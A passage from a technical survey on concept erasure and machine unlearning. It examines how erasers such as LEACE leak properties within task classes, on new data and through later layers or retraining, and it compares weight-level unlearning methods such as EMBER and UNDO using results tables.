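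One way around the problem is to sort the erased vectors into 64 clusters and release only each vector's cluster number. The clusters must be fixed before the test, and the bound then covers the cluster number but not the erased vector. The bound also assumes that new people come from the same population as the test set and that the attacker sees nothing else about them.

### Leakage within a task class

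An attacker often also knows the task label. In the X-ray data of He and colleagues, a collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of those without, so someone who knew only the diagnosis could predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. A natural test is to check whether the erased vectors allow a higher AUROC.

LEACE passes this test. Without the diagnosis, the best probe reached 0.804. But when the researchers gave the probe the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the probe could still tell who had a tube:

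| AUROC | Unerased | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE, which erases within each diagnosis, scores worse than LEACE in the first row only because it keeps what the diagnosis reveals about the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two methods leak about the same amount of information about the tube.

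A stronger eraser would not solve the problem. Suppose Z revealed nothing about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Then for every output z,

P(z|tube) − P(z|no tube) = (0.88 − 0.11) · (P(z|collapsed) − P(z|not collapsed)).

Full erasure makes the left side zero, so the right side must also be zero, which means Z contains no information about the diagnosis. He et al. prove this whenever the task and property are two-valued and associated. A fully erased vector that is still useful for the task must therefore leak the property to someone who knows the task label.

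The same thing can happen when the task and the property are unrelated. Let both be independent fair coin flips, and let Z record whether they agree. Z is independent of the property, but anyone who knows the task label can work out the property exactly from Z.

An eraser that uses the label can make the property easier to detect. He and colleagues tested the subtraction described in the first section, which shifts the patients with a tube so that their mean matches everyone else's. With a neural network as the probe, the AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.07 to 0.14 higher than for the unerased vectors. Much of the difference in means comes from the collapsed lungs, so subtracting all of it from a patient with a tube moves that patient away from others with the same diagnosis, which makes the tube easier to detect.

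The choice of probe also matters here. For vectors from two other image models, the researchers chose between a linear probe and a neural network by their scores on all patients, because there were too few patients to choose within each diagnosis. After LEACE, the chosen probes reached 0.671 and 0.648 among patients with the same diagnosis, whereas the neural network alone would have reached 0.723 and 0.731.

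This evidence comes from one pair of labels at one hospital, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On the CelebA faces, where most of the 85 pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, AUROC over all images differed from AUROC within task classes by 0.003 on average. Reporting leakage separately for each class therefore matters most when the task and the property are strongly associated, and it needs no new data.

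### Data unlike the fitting data

An eraser can pass every test on data like its fitting set but fail on other data. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to separate a sentence's language from its meaning in the vectors of three language models. They fitted it on 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages. They then trained a new linear classifier on part of a different collection of translated sentences and scored it on the rest.

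For languages in the fitting set, the classifier was still right roughly 50% to 80% of the time, compared with at most about 8% for guessing. For six languages outside the fitting set, including German and Swahili, it was right almost every time.

The failure on new languages follows from how LEACE works. With 12 groups, it deletes at most 11 directions, the ones along which their means differ. The mean of the German sentences can also differ from the others along directions that LEACE keeps. For example, in two dimensions, if the fitted groups have means (0,0) and (1,0) and the coordinates are uncorrelated, LEACE deletes the first coordinate. A new group with mean (0,1) still differs from both fitted groups in the second coordinate, which LEACE leaves unchanged.

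Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the result for the fitted languages to the change in the type of text, and suggest that the classifier may also have overfitted. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because it would lower accuracy on held-out sentences, not raise it. The size of the fitting set may have contributed. The ratio of coordinates to examples determines how much of the difference in means remains in new data. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, vectors have 4,096 coordinates and the ratio is 0.13, compared with 0.003 for the biographies.

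The goal was to improve answers in languages other than English, so these failures matter less than they would for privacy. If the goal had been to hide which language a person speaks, the method would have exposed the speakers whose languages were missing from the fitting set.

A skewed fitting set can also make an eraser remove too much. Akbari and colleagues erased race from vectors of tweets and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were linked. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives accuracy on sentiment before erasure and at the point where a probe for race was right 55% of the time:

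| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss to a biased estimate of the dependence between the vectors and race. In the most skewed version of the data, a tweet's sentiment alone is enough to guess its dialect correctly 80% of the time, so an eraser that hides dialect there must also hide much of the sentiment. If the link exists only because of how the tweets were collected, the eraser removes useful information without improving privacy.

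Neither problem shows up on a test set from the same source as the fitting set. A better test is to leave a whole language, hospital or website out of the fitting set, then train and score new probes on data from it, since an attacker may well have labelled examples from a source that wasn't used to fit the eraser.

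## What survives further computation and fine-tuning

People usually train a classifier on an erased vector or put it back into the model that produced it. If the erased vector Z is independent of the property A, and everything afterwards receives only Z, no later layer can recover A, because of the data-processing inequality. Training can't recover A either, however many labelled examples it uses, because the trained network's output is still a function of Z, and every function of Z is independent of A.

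The argument fails in three situations:

- The eraser achieved only linear guardedness, so a nonlinear layer can turn what remains into something a linear probe can read.
- Information reaches later layers by a route the eraser does not cover, such as other tokens or a skip connection.
- Someone retrains the weights before the eraser, so the vectors it receives no longer have the distribution it was built for.

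### When a nonlinear layer restores the property

Linear layers cannot undo linear guardedness, because groups with equal means still have equal means after any linear map, but a single nonlinear layer can undo it. In the first section's example, Z is 0 for every man, and for every woman it is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Many networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. If one unit computes max(0, Z) and another computes max(0, −Z), their sum is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman, so a linear probe on that layer's output can predict gender without error.

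*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) reports this kind of recovery in a speech-recognition model. The researchers linearly erased gender from each layer's input, then trained linear probes on the erased input and on the layer's output. The probes did little better than guessing on the input but recovered some of the information from the output. A simple nonlinear probe could also detect gender in the erased input, especially in the early layers, so some of the information had remained there in nonlinear form.

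The last two layers did not make gender recoverable again. The study argues that the model then discards any gender information left in nonlinear form, since all its later operations are linear. However, a recogniser still picks the highest-scoring output, and this nonlinear step can leak an erased property, as the section on linear projection described.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) found similar evidence earlier, in BERT. It linearly removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers and then trained new probes on the layers after it. The probes' accuracy was only about 6 to 13 percentage points lower than without the erasure. Nonlinear layers may be only part of the explanation, because neighbouring words also give clues. Removing each word's own part of speech doesn't necessarily remove its neighbour's, and a word that follows "the" is probably a noun or an adjective.

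### When information goes around the eraser

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, such as a word fragment or a patch of an image, and its attention layers move information between these vectors. A guarantee that holds for one vector, or for an average of several, may therefore not hold for what the next layer computes from all of them.

AION-1, an astronomy model, represents each galaxy with 585 tokens, most of them image patches. The researchers behind *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* erased a galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small aperture. They fitted LEACE to the average of the token vectors after the first of the model's twelve blocks, then applied it to every token. As a control, they fitted the same kind of eraser to shuffled values of spatial extent. The table gives R², the share of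 the variation that a newly trained linear probe explains:

| Where the probe reads | No erasure | Extent erased | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent, at the eraser's output | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Extent, one attention sub-layer later | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Extent, at the end of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| Redshift, at the eraser's output | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift, one attention sub-layer later | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
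| Redshift, at the end of the encoder | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The eraser edited every token, so the later layers must have recovered extent from the erased vectors. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covered only the average of the token vectors. Suppose an image has two tokens and the galaxy's extent is s. After erasure, the centre token contains s and the edge token contains −s, so their average is always zero. An attention layer that weights the centre token by 3/4 and the edge token by 1/4 outputs s/2, and a linear probe can read the extent from that. The researchers did not establish whether the model rebuilt the old representation of extent or formed a different one.

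The information about extent that returned after the erasure did not fully replace what was removed. The researchers wanted the model to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. A linear probe for redshift had almost recovered one sub-layer after the erasure, but by the end of the encoder it scored 0.053 below the unedited model. With the control eraser, the gap was only about 0.01. So the erasure affected the model's later computation, even though a probe for extent would have shown almost no change.

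Switching off a component can fail to remove a property because other components contain the same information. Of the twelve attention heads in AION-1's first block, the best single predictor of galaxy extent had an R² of 0.767, and the other eleven together reached 0.771. Switching off the best head changed the R² of the model's redshift predictions by less than 0.002. The model does use extent, however. Replacing every galaxy image with a compact spot of the same brightness lowered the redshift R² from 0.931 to 0.556, with the largest drop for the most extended galaxies.

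### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can restore a property, one response is to erase it again at each of them. *LEACE* calls this *concept scrubbing* and applies it to language models as follows:

1. Run a sample of text up to the input of the first layer, fit an eraser there and apply it.
2. Pass the erased vectors through that layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

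The order matters because each erasure changes the vectors at all later layers. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model would use the wrong means and covariances.

The erasers act immediately after the normalisation step at each block's input. A single eraser would not be enough, because in these models a skip connection carries the unerased vector past that point, leaving the property available to the next block. Iterative nullspace projection is too destructive to use at several layers, where it turns a transformer's output into gibberish.

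Fitting the erasers required a sample of about four million tokens. Storing all the intermediate vectors took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them avoids this storage, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

The larger cost is in the model's performance. As the section on linear projection described, scrubbing part of speech more than doubled the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The other models lost even more, as their errors in bits per byte show:

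| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models predict text worse than a rule that uses only token frequencies. Part of speech is central to language, so a large drop in performance is unsurprising, but some of the drop may come from accumulated damage to other information across layers. The random control can't separate these causes, because a few random directions out of thousands usually contain little information of any kind. Scrubbing a narrower property might harm prediction less, but the researchers say this still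 needs testing.

Even then, scrubbing hides the property only from linear probes at each block's input. The block is nonlinear, so it may still use what remains. The speech study also erased gender information at every layer, and most layers recovered some of it before the next eraser removed it again.

### When the earlier weights change

An eraser's guarantee depends on the distribution of the vectors it receives. For example, the fold |X| from the section on fixed functions hides gender when women follow N(−1,1) and men N(1,1). If further training shifts everything the encoder produces by 1, women follow N(0,1) and men N(2,1), and a probe on |X| can then predict gender correctly 78% of the time.

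Training may even favour changes to the encoder that get a property past the eraser. If gender helps with the task, for example, gradient descent reinforces any change that lets gender through. *LEACE* left open whether training would get around linear erasure by encoding a property nonlinearly. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE while training all the weights of their vision model, a nonlinear probe could still read the image background, and linear probes recovered it within two layers.

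An organisation that updates its encoder therefore has to refit and retest the eraser, even if the update was unrelated to the erased property.

### Erasing knowledge from the weights

The erasers so far edit vectors. A different operation changes a model's weights so that a language model can no longer answer questions about a subject, or an image generator can no longer draw an object. The aim is for the model to stay unable to do this even if someone trains it further, rather than to make an output Z independent of a property A. No edit can stop someone with enough data from teaching the model the subject again from scratch, so a fair test is whether the edited model relearns the subject faster than a model that had never learned it would.

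Large models are hard to inspect for leftover knowledge. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to read directly. Each network learned to recognise whether a list of true and false values satisfied any of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause stood for a concept, and its pattern was visible in the first layer's weights. The researchers erased a clause in three ways:

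- **Gradient ascent** trains the network to do badly on that clause.
- **A task vector** is the change in weights that makes a copy of the network better at the clause. The researchers subtracted this change from the original.
- **Distillation** trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples of the other clauses.

They chose settings with which the network no longer detected the clause at all but still recognised the others. Then they fine-tuned it and counted how many passes through the data it took to detect the erased clause 80% of the time, with a limit of 60:

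| Erasure method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | all runs, median 7 passes | 46% of runs, median 37 passes |
| Task vector | all runs, median 10 passes | 83% of runs, median 14 passes |
| Distillation | all runs, median 17 passes | no runs |

The result in the middle column is expected, since the fine-tuning data included the clause. The last column is more worrying, because the network recovered a clause that its new data did not contain. A user who fine-tunes a released edited model could therefore bring the concept back without trying to.

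A possible explanation lies in the weights. After gradient ascent or a task vector, the pattern that encoded the clause pointed in almost the same direction as before. In the distilled network, the pattern was roughly at a right angle to the original. When the researchers fine-tuned networks edited with a task vector on unrelated clauses, 96% to 100% of the length of the weight change lay along the line of the original edit. For a clause with four variables, a change in a random direction would average about 42%.

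Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to reverse the edit. Their measure doesn't distinguish between weights moving back and moving further away, but the erased clause did return, which supports their interpretation. The weights for unerased clauses moved in much the same way, so the reversal doesn't seem specific to the erased concept. It is also unclear how well the result carries over from two-layer networks to large models.

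Image generators show a similar effect at a more realistic scale. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog. After fine-tuning, their basic measure of how often the model produced a gun rose for every method, by 2 to 22 percentage points. The largest rise was from 2% to 24%. But on one of their tests with adversarial prompts, the rate fell for two methods.

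Their own method edits only weights outside the attention heads that fine-tuning changes least. The rate then rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 0% to 34% without this precaution. They acknowledge that neither their method nor the others can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately reteaches the concept.

### Editing the token embeddings

Knowledge can also go around an edit to the weights. Most methods for language models change the MLP layers, the parts of each block that process every token separately. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that knowledge survives in the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. Their method, EMBER, writes the embedding of token t as a sum of shared features fᵢ plus a remainder:

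eₜ = Σ cₜᵢ·fᵢ + remainder.

Each feature may occur in only 1% of the tokens under study. EMBER finds the features that occur mainly in tokens from text about the concept, and another language model checks the list. EMBER then multiplies those features by a strength δ and subtracts them from the embeddings that contain them. For example, the embedding of "Harry" can lose the features it shares with "Hogwarts" and keep the rest.

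The researchers added EMBER to existing methods and erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about each concept. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for text about the concept towards random ones, and CRISP suppresses internal features that such text activates:

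| Model and method | After erasure | After relearning | With EMBER, after erasure | With EMBER, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 22.2% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 26.9% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 29.9% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 29.2% | 42% |

Before erasure, Llama was right 84.4% of the time and Gemma 73.3%. EMBER lowered the final accuracy in every row, but not always by making the erasure more durable. With RMU on Gemma, relearning restored about 13 percentage points without EMBER and 17 with it, so the final accuracy was lower only because accuracy was lower before relearning. The improvement is clearer on Llama, where the best combination, EMBER with a similar factorisation method for the MLP layers, reached only 35% after relearning.

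EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary, and its side effects fall mostly on words closely tied to the removed concept. After EMBER removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. After it removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. EMBER edits only English tokens, so the concept may remain accessible in other languages.

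### Whether randomness helps

A random draw can protect a released vector permanently, as long as nobody learns the random numbers or obtains a second draw. Inside a model, the draw protects the vector only while the randomizing step stays in place and no other route, such as a skip connection, carries the original vector past it. Someone who has the model's weights can also read the vector before the draw.

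Retraining the encoder can defeat a randomized eraser even if the eraser stays the same. The three-cell eraser always sends x2 to cell 3 and x3 to cell 1. If further training makes the encoder output x2 for every woman and x3 for every man, the cell reveals everyone's gender. Differential privacy does not have this weakness because its guarantee covers any two inputs. The guarantee holds whatever the encoder produces, provided the noise and the step that bounds the vectors both remain.

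Noise in the weights can also make suppressed knowledge harder to recover. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing that a model's behaviour is a poor guide to what its weights contain. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both languages. When both models were fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised network trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

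Starting from random weights is expensive, so their method, UNDO, starts from damaged ones:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an existing method, which gives a model with weights θ.
2. Make a damaged copy with weights (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N, where N is random noise.
3. Train the copy to imitate the suppressed model until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the abilities worth keeping, or has gone through the training data once.

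The number α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. Raising α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but lengthened the repair. At its strongest, UNDO made the ability as hard to relearn as it was for a model trained from scratch on filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation that training took. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

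For most values of α, changing β, the amount of noise, made little difference. In a test on Gemma 2 2B with questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to zero, so they shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. The model still became more resistant to relearning. Shrinking the weights removes no information, since anyone could reverse it by multiplying, so the resistance must come from the training that follows, presumably because it overwrites much of what the old weights contained.

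With α = 1, none of the old weights remain, so the new network can learn the unwanted ability only from the old model's outputs or the training texts. Those outputs are then a bottleneck, like the erased vector Z. With a smaller α, information about the ability can also reach the new network through what remains of the old weights. The outputs also have to be free of the unwanted ability. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, a model that still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right produced a less resistant copy than one that got 1.3% right.

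The researchers draw the noise once, while making the model, so the finished network is deterministic and UNDO is not a randomized eraser. Nothing in the method makes an output independent of a property. The evidence that it works comes from relearning tests, and a stronger relearning attempt might overturn it. On Gemma, UNDO also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and performance. The researchers suspect that they trained the copy too briefly, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data.

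Random noise can also be a poor substitute for a targeted edit. Suslik and colleagues added noise to the same token embeddings that EMBER edits, scaled to the size of EMBER's change to each token. Llama still answered 76.9% of the questions about the erased concepts correctly, compared with 45.8% after EMBER's edit alone.
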